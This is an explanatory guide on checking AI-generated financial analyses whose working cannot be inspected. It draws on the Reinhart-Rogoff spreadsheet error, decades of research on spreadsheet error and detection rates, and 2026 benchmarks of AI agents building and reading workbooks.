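# How to check an AI-generated analysis when its working cannot be inspected

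## What a reviewer loses when an AI returns only an answer

People who must act on a calculation usually want to check it first, as a bank officer does before approving a loan assessment or a finance director does before signing a forecast. For decades, much of that checking has happened in spreadsheets, where each cell holds either a typed value or a formula that computes a value from other cells. AI systems built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do many of the same calculations but often return only the answer.

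The *working* of a calculation is everything between the inputs and the answer: the data selected, the formulas applied and the intermediate values. An *intermediate artifact* is a file containing the working that a reviewer can open, such as a workbook (a spreadsheet file) or a script (a short program). A spreadsheet exposes its working even if the author documents nothing, because a reviewer can read the same formulas that produce the answer.

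### A loan that fails its test

Suppose a company borrows 1,000,000 at 8% interest and repays the loan in five equal annual payments of 250,456. The lender requires the company's cash flow each year to be at least 1.20 times the payment, which leaves some cushion if business is worse than planned. The working fits in a small table.

| Year | Cash flow | Payment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290,000 | 250,456 | 1.16 |
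| 2 | 320,000 | 250,456 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 340,000 | 250,456 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 360,000 | 250,456 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 380,000 | 250,456 | 1.52 |

The lowest ratio is 1.16, so the loan fails. Suppose the lender asks an AI system for the lowest ratio and gets back a single figure. If the system leaves out year 1, it will return 1.28. If it averages the five years instead of taking the lowest, it will return 1.35. The loan would pass with either figure, and both look ordinary for a healthy borrower.

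In a workbook, both faults are visible in the formula. If the ratios are in cells D2 to D6, the answer cell should contain `=MIN(D2:D6)`. The dropped year would appear as `=MIN(D3:D6)` and the averaging as `=AVERAGE(D2:D6)`. A reviewer who clicks on the cell might notice either fault, but a reviewer who has only "1.28" has no formula to check. Even with the formula, a reviewer could still miss the fault, since most working spreadsheets contain errors and inspection is an unreliable way to find them.

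### The debt study that would not reproduce

The best-known case of a reviewer working first without a workbook and then with one involves "Growth in a Time of Debt", a 2010 economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. They sorted the postwar years of 20 advanced economies into four groups by public debt relative to GDP, and averaged economic growth in each group. Growth averaged between 2.8% and 4.1% in the three lower-debt groups, and −0.1% where debt exceeded 90% of GDP. Politicians who wanted to cut public spending cited the result widely.

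Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's analysis and could not. They had posted their country data online with full source notes. But *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) explains that the posted files gave no guidance on which data series, years and methods Reinhart and Rogoff had used in their paper.

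Herndon's first attempts from the public data came out close to the figure he and his co-authors would later present as correct, but he could do very little with that result. It disagreed with the published number, and the difference could have arisen because he had picked the wrong series, Reinhart and Rogoff had, the two sides had averaged differently, or someone had made a mistake. When people can't tell which explanation is right, they fall back on reputation. In the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), Robert Pollin, one of Herndon's professors, recalled his own first reaction: "he's a student; he's got to be wrong".

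Herndon asked for the full documentation three times, according to Pollin's *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication* (2014). Reinhart sent the working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013, and the critique was online eleven days later.

A formula in the workbook averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The workbook also omitted early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, although data existed. This reduced New Zealand's high-debt record to a single year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Because the workbook averaged by country, that one year carried as much weight as Britain's nineteen years of high debt. Someone had also miscopied New Zealand's −7.6 as −7.9. The published average used 71 of the 110 available country-years with debt above 90% of GDP.

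In the version that the *Cambridge Journal of Economics* published that December, Herndon and colleagues measured the effect of each problem. With all the data included and every country-year weighted equally, growth in the high-debt group averages 2.2%. The row error, the missing years and the weighting each lower that to 1.9% on their own. Together, the missing years and the weighting lower it to 0.3%, because the weighting gives New Zealand's one remaining year more influence. Adding the row error brings it to 0.0%, and the miscopied figure accounts for the last tenth of a percentage point. The row error became the best known of these problems, but nobody could have worked out from the originally published figures that its effect was fairly small.

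In their April 2013 reply, *Responding to Our Critics*, Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the calculation error but wrote that they "adamantly deny" selective exclusion and unconventional weighting. They pointed out that their paper gave significant weight to medians, which one odd year distorts much less. In *Errata* the following month, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) named the same five countries and agreed that the row error accounted for 0.3 points. They had also checked every cell and found a few blanks that should have held values. Their corrected average for the high-debt group was 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which historical series they used for New Zealand.

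The workbook settled the row error, which the authors conceded on the night they received the critique, and turned the rest of the argument into a dispute about method that other economists could join. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classifies the row error as a very ordinary mistake, a formula range that stops short of the data. The AI system that drops year 1 of the loan makes the same mistake.

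### What a reviewer can open

AI analyses arrive in at least five forms, and the dropped year looks different in each.

| Form of delivery | What a reviewer can open | How the dropped year would look |
|---|---|---|
| A number in a chat | The text around the number | "The lowest ratio is 1.28" |
| Values pasted into cells | Inputs and intermediate values, if the AI included them; no formulas | Four ratios where there should be five, or a lone 1.28 |
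| A workbook with live formulas | Every formula and the cells it draws on | `=MIN(D3:D6)` |
| A script | Every instruction, and the data if they come with it | `min(ratios[1:])` |
| A dashboard | Charts and filters; the logic underneath only if its maker grants access | A green tile reading 1.28 |

Of these, the chat answer gives a reviewer the least to check. Ellegood (2026) complains in *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* that when researchers ask chatbots to summarize or code interview data, the result often comes with no clear record of which evidence the system considered or how it applied its instructions. Ellegood concedes that human coders are not fully transparent either, but they usually work within procedures that make them account for their interpretations. A chat answer can include an explanation. For the loan, an explanation that lists five ratios would help because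 the reader could redo the divisions. One that only describes the method ("I computed the ratio for each year and took the minimum") would read the same whether or not the system had dropped year 1.

Pasted values are more misleading, because the file looks like a working spreadsheet. For *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), finance experts inspected workbooks built by AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. The Excel add-ins from Anthropic and OpenAI, along with ChatGPT Pro, tended to enter finished values, typically correct ones, where a professional would have written formulas. In one trading simulation of more than a thousand rows, the web version of Claude filled the output columns with results it had computed elsewhere, and the AI judge grading the attempt called the spreadsheet model "unauditable". Even if the pasted 1.16 is correct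 now, it will not update when the lender wants to see the result at 9% interest.

Live formulas give a reviewer the most to check. In another attempt from the same benchmark, an agent calculated a yearly earnings figure by adding up the wrong run of quarters, but the quarters were so alike that the total still matched the expected number. A reviewer comparing only the answers would have passed it, and needed the formula to find the error.

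Still, a reviewer may be able to open a file and not be able to follow it. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) had more than 20 agents build financial models from scratch, and found that on harder tasks the agents wrote long nested formulas that are very hard to review. In dozens of workbooks, the master error flag could show "OK" while some of the checks behind it were broken. One such flag counted the cells that contained the word "FAIL" and so missed every cell where the check itself had crashed. A reviewer would have to read that formula to learn that the flag was unreliable.

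Some of a workbook's contents may be hidden. Thorne and Collins collected 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures, and in 12 of them the harm came from hidden rows and sheets or from embedded copies of source data that Excel stores behind a summary table. The worst was a British Ministry of Defence file whose hidden rows exposed the details of roughly 18,700 Afghan applicants. These failures were mostly leaks, not miscalculations, but a reviewer should still unhide everything before starting.

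A script records the calculation as completely as a workbook does, but only for people who can read code. For example, a reader needs to know that Python counts from zero to see that the `[1:]` in the table drops the first year. A dashboard may rest on an equally complete script, but its readers usually see only the results it displays.

### Which work will keep its spreadsheets

Hjálmar Gíslason, a software founder, argues that the handmade spreadsheet is disappearing for most purposes. People who once planned a household budget in Excel now ask an AI and get a report or a small web app. Team dashboards and sales pipelines are moving to generated web pages with the logic in Python or JavaScript. He expects spreadsheets to last for years in high-stakes finance, such as merger models and anything that auditors or regulators will examine, because the people accountable for the numbers check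 them cell by cell, and far more of them can read spreadsheets than code. In Gíslason's terms, nobody can verify a bare number in a chat or see how the system reached it.

Gíslason has a commercial interest in this forecast. Gíslason's own biography describes the founder as chief executive of GRID, whose spreadsheet technology AI companies use, and GRID advertises that a leading language-model platform includes this technology. The company would benefit if, as the essay predicts, spreadsheets survive in their most lucrative uses and making machine calculations trustworthy becomes a great commercial opportunity. The essay also gives no figures on how fast any of this is happening. Still, the distinction it draws seems sound, and its prediction that spreadsheets will lose ground nearly everywhere else does little to promote GRID's product.

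The debt study suggests one amendment: keeping the work in a spreadsheet protects a reviewer only if the file comes with the answer. The study's high-stakes analysis was in a spreadsheet, but for three years that helped no outside reader, because the file stayed with its authors.

### Never written, thrown away or withheld

When the working is missing, the useful request depends on why.

Sometimes there is no working to inspect. A language model can produce an answer in a single pass, which *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes as having no scratch work and no checking. Any arithmetic happens inside the model, and no text or file records it. If a reviewer asks "how did you get 1.28?", the model will write a new explanation and may also do a new calculation. It is better to ask the model to redo the analysis in a workbook, with formulas for all five years, and to take the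 answer from there. If the workbook gives 1.16, the reviewer has reason to doubt the original answer.

In other cases the system wrote the working and then discarded it. Yen and colleagues suspect this of the agents that pasted correct values into cells, presumably after running the calculation in another environment. A reviewer can ask for the original script before the temporary workspace disappears. If it has already gone, a new script that yields the same figures is a weaker substitute, because it shows one way to reach 1.28 and the discarded script may have used another. An easy way to prevent this is to tell the agent in its instructions to save every file it calculates with.

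A model's written reasoning can also be lost. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, another guide for developers, describes a standard multi-step conversation in which the questions and answers carry over from one step to the next but the reasoning text does not. When a user then asks a follow-up question, the model no longer has its earlier reasoning.

Sometimes the working exists but somebody is withholding it. Herndon was in this position. Another economist had the workbook, and the right move was to keep asking for it. Even once the three critics had the file, Pollin reports, Reinhart preferred that they not post it or pass it on. With commercial AI systems, the vendor withholds the working. Anthropic returns the model's full reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted form. On its current models, readable text is off by default, and a developer who switches it on gets a summary written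 by a different model. No setting returns the original in readable form. OpenAI also offers a summary on request and withholds the raw reasoning, though it reports the length. In its documentation's example, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens (word fragments) that the customer pays for are reasoning that the customer cannot read.

A reviewer in this position should ask whoever runs the software to turn on the reasoning summary, but should not expect to get the rest of the reasoning by rewording the prompt. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse such requests. Asking for an intermediate artifact, such as a loan schedule, is more promising, because a vendor that keeps its model's reasoning private has no reason to withhold one. The lender doesn't need all 1,024 tokens if it gets five ratios and a formula it can click on.

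## Which errors to expect and how often

Suppose the lender does get the loan workbook. It has seven formulas: one for the payment, five for the ratios and one for the lowest ratio. The chance that at least one is wrong depends on who or what wrote them. Researchers have been measuring that chance for human authors since the 1980s.

### How often people get a cell wrong

The usual measure is the *cell error rate*, the percentage of cells that contain an error, not counting correct formulas that use a wrong number from another cell. In a typical experiment, volunteers build a spreadsheet from a word problem with a known solution, so the researcher can compare the two and find every mistake. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, averages 14 such studies, in which 967 people worked alone, and gets 3.9%. People make errors at about the same rate in similar tasks.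 In four large collections of industrial code inspections, inspectors found 1.9 to 3.7 errors per hundred lines, and Panko puts the usual range for work of this difficulty at 1% to 5%.

Panko's *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000) reports that about half of the spreadsheets built in experiments contained an error, though most had only 25 to 50 cells. Participants mostly did not suspect their errors. In one experiment, the median participant estimated a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% had made one. MBA students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet development experience did not do significantly better than undergraduates.

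Error rates are harder to measure in workbooks in real use, because there is no set of correct answers to compare them with. Panko's later paper reports errors in 94% of 85 workbooks that inspectors, mostly from commercial audit firms, spent several days on. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, show that there is little support for the average cell error rate of 5.2% that is also cited for such workbooks. Thirty of the 43 workbooks behind that average were project-finance models under review by one consulting firm. Its auditors had raised issues, which were not necessarily errors, with 6.9% of the formulas in the first drafts. The models then went through an average of six revisions. Powell and colleagues conclude that nobody can give managers a reliable error rate, though their own audits persuaded them that the true rate is not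 negligible.

One of those audits, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), shows that issues can far outnumber errors. The same three researchers examined 25 workbooks from five organizations and raised 381 issues, of which the developers accepted 117 as errors. In one workbook, 50 issues yielded six errors. Five of the six changed a figure, and the largest changes were 28.8% and $32 million. According to *Auditing spreadsheets* (2016), 14 of the 25 workbooks (56%) contained errors, well below 94%.

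The lower count may partly reflect less searching. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) notes that in a related audit of 50 workbooks, the team's inspectors spent an average of 3.25 hours on each and may have missed errors. But some workbooks do seem to be free of errors. The researchers found none in the five that one firm supplied. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) argues that this can't have been luck, and that the firm must have had several people test every cell repeatedly or used an equally effective method. So it is fair to expect an error rate of 1% to 5% in an untested draft, though a careful organization can do much better.

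### From one cell to a hundred

Even if each formula is unlikely to be wrong, an analysis with many formulas is likely to contain an error. If each formula has a probability *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that *n* formulas are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 formulas and a 2% error rate, that is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one error is about 87%.

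| Cell error rate | 7 formulas (the loan) all correct | 25 formulas all correct | 100 formulas all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 78% | 37% |
| 2% | 87% | 60% | 13% |
| 5% | 70% | 28% | 0.6% |

Independence here means that an error in one cell doesn't change the chance of an error in another. Real workbooks often break this assumption because people copy formulas. The five ratios in the loan are one formula copied down a column, and if it is wrong in year 1, it is probably wrong in year 5. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) reports that each separate mistake in the audit of 50 workbooks affected about ten cells on average. If 100 cells are ten formulas copied ten times each, and each formula has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of no errors is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. The expected number of wrong cells is still two, but they occur in groups. The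 100 in the calculation should therefore be a count of distinct formulas.

Error rates also vary between workbooks. Powell and colleagues describe three workbooks from one industrial firm with error rates of 0.08%, 1.3% and 6.7%. At those rates, a sheet of 100 independent formulas would have no errors 92%, 27% and 0.1% of the time.

Not every error makes the current answer wrong. Of the 1,832 error cells in those three workbooks, only 241 were quantitative errors. Many of the errors auditors report are *latent errors*, which don't affect the current answer but will make it wrong when the inputs change. For example, an interest rate typed into a formula is harmless until the rate changes. The 13% is the chance that a sheet has no errors at all, so the chance that its answer is correct is higher.

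Nobody has published a comparable cell error rate for AI-built workbooks. Thorne and Collins expect errors to cluster more in these workbooks, since a system that generates a wrong formula may repeat it everywhere the formula is needed.

### Slips, faulty logic and omissions

The most widely used classification, by Panko and Halverson, sorts wrong numbers by how they came about. A *mechanical* error is a slip, such as mistyping a number or pointing to the wrong cell. A *logic* error is a wrong method, or a right method written as the wrong formula. An *omission* leaves out something that belongs in the model. In the loan example, a range that stops one row short because somebody released the mouse too early is a mechanical error. Dividing the payment by the cash flow is a logic error, and forgetting a yearly fee that the contract counts as part of the payment is an omission.

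Panko reports the mix of error types in two experiments. In the first, 45% of the errors were logic errors, 23% were mechanical and 31% were omissions. In the second, 44% were logic errors, 3% were mechanical and 53% were omissions. Participants in the second experiment were told that crews of two would work three eight-hour days, and almost all the omissions came from people who forgot to multiply by one of those numbers. So the wording of a request can greatly change the mix, and a reviewer shouldn't expect the same percentages in a different job.

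A more basic difficulty is that the classification depends on what happened while the author was working, which a reviewer, unlike an experimenter, usually can't watch. Powell and colleagues make this objection to several such schemes. A reviewer who finds `=MIN(D3:D6)` doesn't know whether the author slipped or believed that the lender had waived the test in year 1.

For AI work, a simpler division is more useful. An *implementation error* occurs when the system interprets the task correctly but makes a mistake in the calculation. A *misreading* occurs when the system answers a different question from the one asked. Dropping year 1 by accident is an implementation error. Returning 1.35, the average ratio, is probably a misreading, because the average is correct but the lender didn't ask for it. The reviewer can often tell the two apart by comparing the request with the formula.

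### What the public failures have in common

Error rates are a poor guide to which errors do damage. To study damaging errors, Thorne and Collins used the list of "horror stories" that the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group has kept for two decades. They took 101 cases from 1995 to early 2024, added 28 from mid-2024 to 2026, and removed duplicates, unconfirmed cases and a case about a Babylonian clay tablet. They report that 121 cases remained, although subtracting the ten exclusions they mention from 129 would leave 119. The discrepancy is too small to affect the pattern. ChatGPT proposed a first set of groups from the case descriptions. Thorne and Collins then read each case, moved those it had misplaced and refined the definitions, ending with twelve categories and each case in exactly one.

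Ordinary mistakes are the most common, accounting for 71 cases: 35 formula and logic errors, 19 data entry errors and 17 errors in data handling, such as copying and sorting. In 1995 an accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left the minus sign off a $1.3 billion loss, and the fund had to withdraw a dividend it had promised. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund lost about $92 million because of one mistyped date. In 2026 Sutter County in California received about $105 million in school money instead of $25 million because a row had shifted in an Excel file.

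Failures from hidden or embedded data are the only category that has clearly grown, with one case between 1995 and 2009, one in 2010–14, two in 2015–19 and eight since 2020. Thorne and Collins ran an extra search for the period since 2020, which has the most cases overall, but hidden data's share of failures also rose, from about 5% before 2020 to 19% since. Of all 121 failures, 32 belong to categories in which every number may be correct.

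The list cannot yield an error rate, because nobody knows how many workbooks were in use without incident. It also overrepresents severe cases that reached the press, and severity depends mostly on what a workbook is for. A spreadsheet error in Snyder County, Pennsylvania, led to the discovery of $330,000 in unexpected revenue, while a £5.2 million arithmetic error helped to bring down Conviviality, a British drinks company that was already fragile. Misreadings are probably underrepresented, because people may never notice that a sound calculation measured the wrong quantity, whereas a missing minus sign eventually produces a result that conflicts with the facts.

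### How AI agents fail at the same work

MBABench-2.0, an October 2026 benchmark by Poeltl and colleagues, is the nearest thing to a field audit of AI agents. Finance experts wrote its 101 tasks and estimate that the longest would take an experienced modeler 33 hours. An agent receives a workbook with instructions, assumptions and a list of questions, and must build a financial model that answers them. The benchmark grades the result against 129 criteria, from correct answers to legible columns. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passes 16% of the tasks.

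To pass, an agent must get every answer right and commit only a few violations of the other criteria, many of which concern layout and documentation, so an 84% failure rate does not mean that AI gets 84% of financial models wrong. On correctness alone, the best agent succeeds on 59% of the tasks rated medium or harder and 45% of the hard ones, and the top agents largely solve the easy ones. Even these scores are strict, because one wrong answer fails the whole task. One task has 130 questions, and an agent with a 99.5% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, would answer them all correctly only about half the time. The graders also reject a correct number if the agent typed it in instead of calculating it in the workbook.

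Poeltl and colleagues give no human pass rate because, they say, it would depend on how experienced the modelers were, how long they had and whether anyone reviewed their work. That is reasonable, but without a human pass rate the benchmark can't show whether agents make more mistakes than people do.

Its analysis of causes is more useful to a reviewer. The researchers went through every attempt with a wrong result and identified five.

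| Main cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full month's salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgment | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while an agreed credit line sat unused |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Implementation error | 11% | Modeling 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| Missing sense check | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

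Stronger and weaker agents differ sharply in the kinds of errors they make. Among the 12 agents built on Claude and GPT models, 85% of erroneous attempts are due to misreading and poor judgment, and 13% to errors in building or delivering the model. Among the eight built on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen, the figures are 52% and 47%.

Poeltl and colleagues report that the stronger agents make far fewer errors in building and delivery than the weaker agents, but no fewer in misreading or judgment. The 85% therefore does not mean that stronger agents misread more. If 100 failures by the weaker agents include 52 from misreading or judgment and 47 from building or delivery, reducing the 47 to 8 and leaving the rest unchanged makes the split 85% and 13%. In one example of misreading, on the task with 130 questions, seven agents gave the balance of a company's share capital, 933.6 million, when the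 question asked for the cash movement, 26.4 million.

The comparison is between different models at one time, so it only suggests what will happen as a given model improves. Identifying the cause of an error also takes judgment. For *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese finance exams, an author independently labeled 30 failures to test an automatic classifier and agreed with it on 26. All four disagreements were over whether the model had lacked the relevant knowledge or had misread the question or reasoned badly from what it knew, and none involved arithmetic. The distinction between misreading and poor judgment is therefore less reliable than the distinction between either of them and a calculation error.

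### Correct items, incomplete answers

Unlike MBABench, which tests building a workbook, *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests reading one. Professionals in 13 fields wrote 70 requests about complete files, such as finding the tenancies in a property portfolio with discounts about to end or leases that can be broken. An answer passes only if it meets every rubric criterion for its task, and there are 791 criteria in total. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing on 38.3% of attempts, and the median pass rate across 20 model configurations was 19.3%.

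These scores are a poor guide to everyday reliability, because each author began with work at which AI models had already failed. The four failures that Garre and colleagues examine are more instructive, although four cases cannot show how common each kind is. In the property task, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 listed six tenancies, all correct, but missed three more that qualified only through a break clause on another tab. When asked for the codes that identify housebound patients, GPT-6 Astra gave three correct codes out of eight. In the third case the evidence was in a diagram pasted onto a sheet, and in the fourth it was on a tab that the model never connected to the question.

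A reviewer who checked the six tenancies one by one would have found nothing wrong.

### Where the remaining errors lie

Other results from the second half of 2026 are mostly consistent with this. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), AI agents wrote code to reproduce figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, under four set-ups with 90 runs each. When the code ran, its output was wrong 65% of the time under the weakest set-up and 21% under the best. In 39 of the weakest set-up's runs, the agent selected the wrong data. Once agents chose the right data, most of the remaining errors were answers in the wrong units or shape. Only one to four runs per set-up produced plain wrong values. *Fail Loudly* (2026) calls such results silent errors, because they look plausible and nothing signals a failure.

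*OfficePrism* (2026) reports similar results for business databases. The best system in the paper, built on the Kimi K3 model, failed 101 of 420 tasks. Wrong, extra or missing items made up nearly three quarters of the faults in its answers, often because the system picked the wrong one of two similarly named records or set a filter slightly wrong.

Errors labelled "calculation" may have little to do with arithmetic. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) re-examines a contest on company filings in which systems had to supply a reported value and a calculated one. Under one of the contest's rules, the second value follows directly from the first, without arithmetic. The two joint winners made 12 and 13 calculation errors, and at least 11 and 12 of these, or about 92%, fell under that rule. Those errors came from accepting a wrong starting value or applying the wrong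 procedure. The same method accounts for half or more of the calculation errors in only nine of the 23 ranked entries, so the finding is firmest for the best systems.

*DataSpace* (2026) found a different pattern. Of 136 failures by an agent running on Grok 4.5, 52% occurred while the agent was writing out its answer and 23% came from misunderstanding the task. In 60 cases, it had the result it needed but then added or left out columns. Grok models are in MBABench's weaker group, where building and delivery errors are also common, so the two studies may not conflict. But a reviewer shouldn't assume that every system has stopped making simple mistakes.

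For the strongest systems, though, checking the sums now addresses the smaller part of the problem. If the loan workbook contains `=AVERAGE(D2:D6)`, a reviewer who recalculates it will get 1.35 every time. To find the error, the reviewer has to reread the request, which was for the "lowest" figure, not the average.

Before looking at the answer, the reviewer writes down what the request specifies. For the loan, that means all five years, each year's cash flow divided by that year's payment, the lowest ratio and a threshold of 1.20. The reviewer then looks for each item in the answer. Because the request covers five years, the answer should include five ratios. If the answer is a bare number, the reviewer should also ask the system to define it and list the data it used.

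Some requests don't specify a choice, such as whether cash flow means before or after tax. The reviewer then needs to know what a lender would normally expect, because they can't determine this from the request or the arithmetic. The reviewer also needs to check the sums, since the agent that modeled 45 loan payments instead of 46 left out the last one despite clear instructions.

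## How many errors human reviewers find

When an AI system doesn't show its working, a reviewer has to check the answer some other way. It is fair to compare any such check with a person reading the formulas, who also misses errors. To measure how many, researchers plant mistakes, called *seeded errors*, in a spreadsheet and record the share that people find, called the *detection rate*.

### Eight planted errors

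In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors on average. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in 20 groups of three, and the groups reported 83%.

*Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2006) explains that the students had to keep working for 45 minutes even if they wanted to finish early. Students in another group, whom the original article left out, could stop when they felt they had done all they could. They took 32 minutes on average and found 52% of the errors.

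Human reviewers typically find about 63% of errors. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014) gives the same figure for eight laboratory experiments with 982 participants. By 2016 Panko had counted nine experiments, in which reviewers found an average of 60% of errors.

It is less clear how much experience helps. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes a 1993 experiment in which people found 56% of the errors. Certified accountants did slightly better than MBA students, but experienced spreadsheet users did no better than inexperienced ones. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) found a larger gap between professionals and students. Its 13 professionals corrected 72% of 42 seeded errors, in less time than its 34 accounting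 and finance students, who corrected 58%. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the earlier experiment missed the difference because participants rated their own expertise. But 13 is a small sample, and the students did better on one formula, which had a spending limit of 7,000 instead of 70,000.

People who inspected more cells also tended to correct more errors. Bishop and McDaid recorded every cell that people selected, and the number of cells inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in errors corrected.

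Inspection helps a lot even if it finds only 63% of errors. In the earlier example, 100 distinct formulas, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, had only a 13% chance of all being right. If one reader finds and fixes 63% of the errors, each formula's chance of still being wrong falls to 0.02 × 0.37, or 0.74%, and the chance that all 100 are right rises to 48%. If a group finds and fixes 83%, that chance rises to 71%. These figures assume that readers correctly fix what they find, but in Bishop and McDaid's experiment, 38% of the professionals corrected a faulty reference to another sheet, while 46% noticed the fault and changed it to something else that was wrong.

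### What readers miss

Reviewers find some errors much more often than others. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* reproduces results from a 2004 thesis by Warren Anderson, who gave 65 people a spreadsheet with 15 seeded errors. The participants had used spreadsheets for an average of nearly seven years, and they found 37% of the errors. Anderson also tested 11 automatic checking tools, which found an average of 27%.

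| Seeded error | People who found it | Average score of the tools |
|---|---|---|
| A variable left out | 58% | 18% |
| A range that stops short | 52% | 55% |
| A typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| A number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| A faulty lookup formula | 6% | 9% |

The second row is the year left out of the loan analysis. If Anderson's participants are typical, about half of experienced users would notice that `=MIN(D3:D6)` should start at D2.

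When something is missing from a spreadsheet, reviewers have no cell to examine. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, reports that the students in the 1999 experiment found omissions much less often than other errors. The same paper describes a study in which students solving mathematical problems caught 83% of their own execution errors, such as miscalculations, but none of the steps they had skipped.

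Seeded errors may also be easier to find than real ones, because people tend to plant mistakes that are simple to define. Aurigemma and Panko therefore used 44 spreadsheets containing 97 real errors made by students. Other students, each inspecting one spreadsheet, found 56% of the errors. They found 69% of the execution errors, where the student had the right plan but entered it wrongly, and 48% of the planning errors, where the plan itself was wrong. Errors in AI work may be harder for reviewers to find, since the strongest systems now fail mostly through misreading and poor judgment, which are closer to planning errors.

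*Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) suggests an even steeper decline, with people detecting 85–99% of slips, 40–60% of formula errors and almost none of the errors in a model's overall design, including omissions. Panko calls these numbers rough, and they fit poorly with Anderson's detection rates of 32% for a typing error and 58% for a missing variable. One reason may be that Panko's estimates draw on studies of people building models as well as checking them, and people catch many of their own slips as they type.

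### Automatic checkers

Software that scans a workbook for suspicious cells was almost useless on the 97 natural errors, so it could not have replaced a human reader. Five students ran Excel's built-in error checker and a commercial tool, Spreadsheet Professional, over the same spreadsheets. The students already knew where the errors were and only had to decide whether each tool had flagged them in a way that might help an inspector. They counted five useful flags out of 970 opportunities.

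Two other studies are more favorable to the tools. In a 2001 test with 17 seeded errors, the best tool scored 84%, although the person who planted the errors also graded the tools. In the audit of 50 operational workbooks by Powell and colleagues, software found about 80% of the errors identified. But the auditors ran the software first, so the people who read the formulas afterward could only find errors it had missed. Nobody knows how many errors both missed. The tools also included maps of a workbook's structure, which Aurigemma and Panko did not test.

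Anderson's tools were far better than people at spotting numbers stored as text, but far worse at spotting wrong ranges. It therefore makes sense to run a checker first, then read the formulas even if the checker finds nothing.

### Why a second reader adds less than expected

Panko's groups of three found 83% of the errors, which is less than two readers would find together if each found 63% and their misses were unrelated. Two such readers would both miss 0.37 × 0.37, or about 14%, of the errors, so together they would find 86%. Three would find 95%.

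Bad meetings explain very little of this shortfall. The groups found no new errors together and only pooled what their members had found. One group lost an error that a member had found, but that is one out of a possible 160. Bishop and McDaid removed the meeting by combining the individual results of every possible trio of students. The trios found 81% of the errors on average, compared with the 93% expected if the students' misses were unrelated.

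The main problem is that readers tend to miss the same errors. If four of the eight errors are easy and 95% of readers find each one, while four are hard and only 31% do, the average is still 63%. Two readers would find nearly all the easy errors but only 52% of the hard ones, for a total of 76%. Three would find 84%, close to Panko's result. In general, a pair falls short of the ideal 86% by the variance of the detection rate across errors, which is 0.32² in this invented example, or about ten percentage points. Misses that readers share are called *correlated errors*.

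Software reviewers also miss many errors. In one experiment that Panko describes, individuals found 23% of the seeded errors in a program and teams of three found 44%. If the reviewers' misses had been independent of each other, the teams would have found about 54%.

Building a spreadsheet together also reduces errors, but two people may not be enough. In *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?*, Panko and Halverson (1996) found errors in 5.6% of cells when students worked alone, 3.8% in pairs and 1.9% in groups of four. The improvement for pairs was small enough to be chance. Groups were good at preventing omissions, but poor at preventing errors that one member would have trouble proving to the others. In their later study, *An Experiment In Collaborative Spreadsheet Development* (2001), groups of three made 78% fewer errors than individuals. The groups that worked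 together most smoothly were more likely to make errors.

More readers still help, because Panko's groups gained most on the errors that individuals found hardest to find. But they should read separately and then combine their lists, since searching together seems to add nothing.

### Reviewers' confidence in their own checking

Panko reports that the students in the 1999 experiment were overconfident when they inspected alone. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2008) describes overconfidence among students who built spreadsheets. Panko showed a class that most of those who had built a spreadsheet alone had made an error. When asked whether they were among the few who had got it right, well over half of these students raised their hands.

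Panko's explanation is that people remember the errors they catch but don't know how many remain, so every correction makes them feel more capable. Even experts tend to judge their own accuracy well only if they regularly get detailed feedback on it. Telling people beforehand how many others had failed at the same task modestly reduced both overconfidence and errors.

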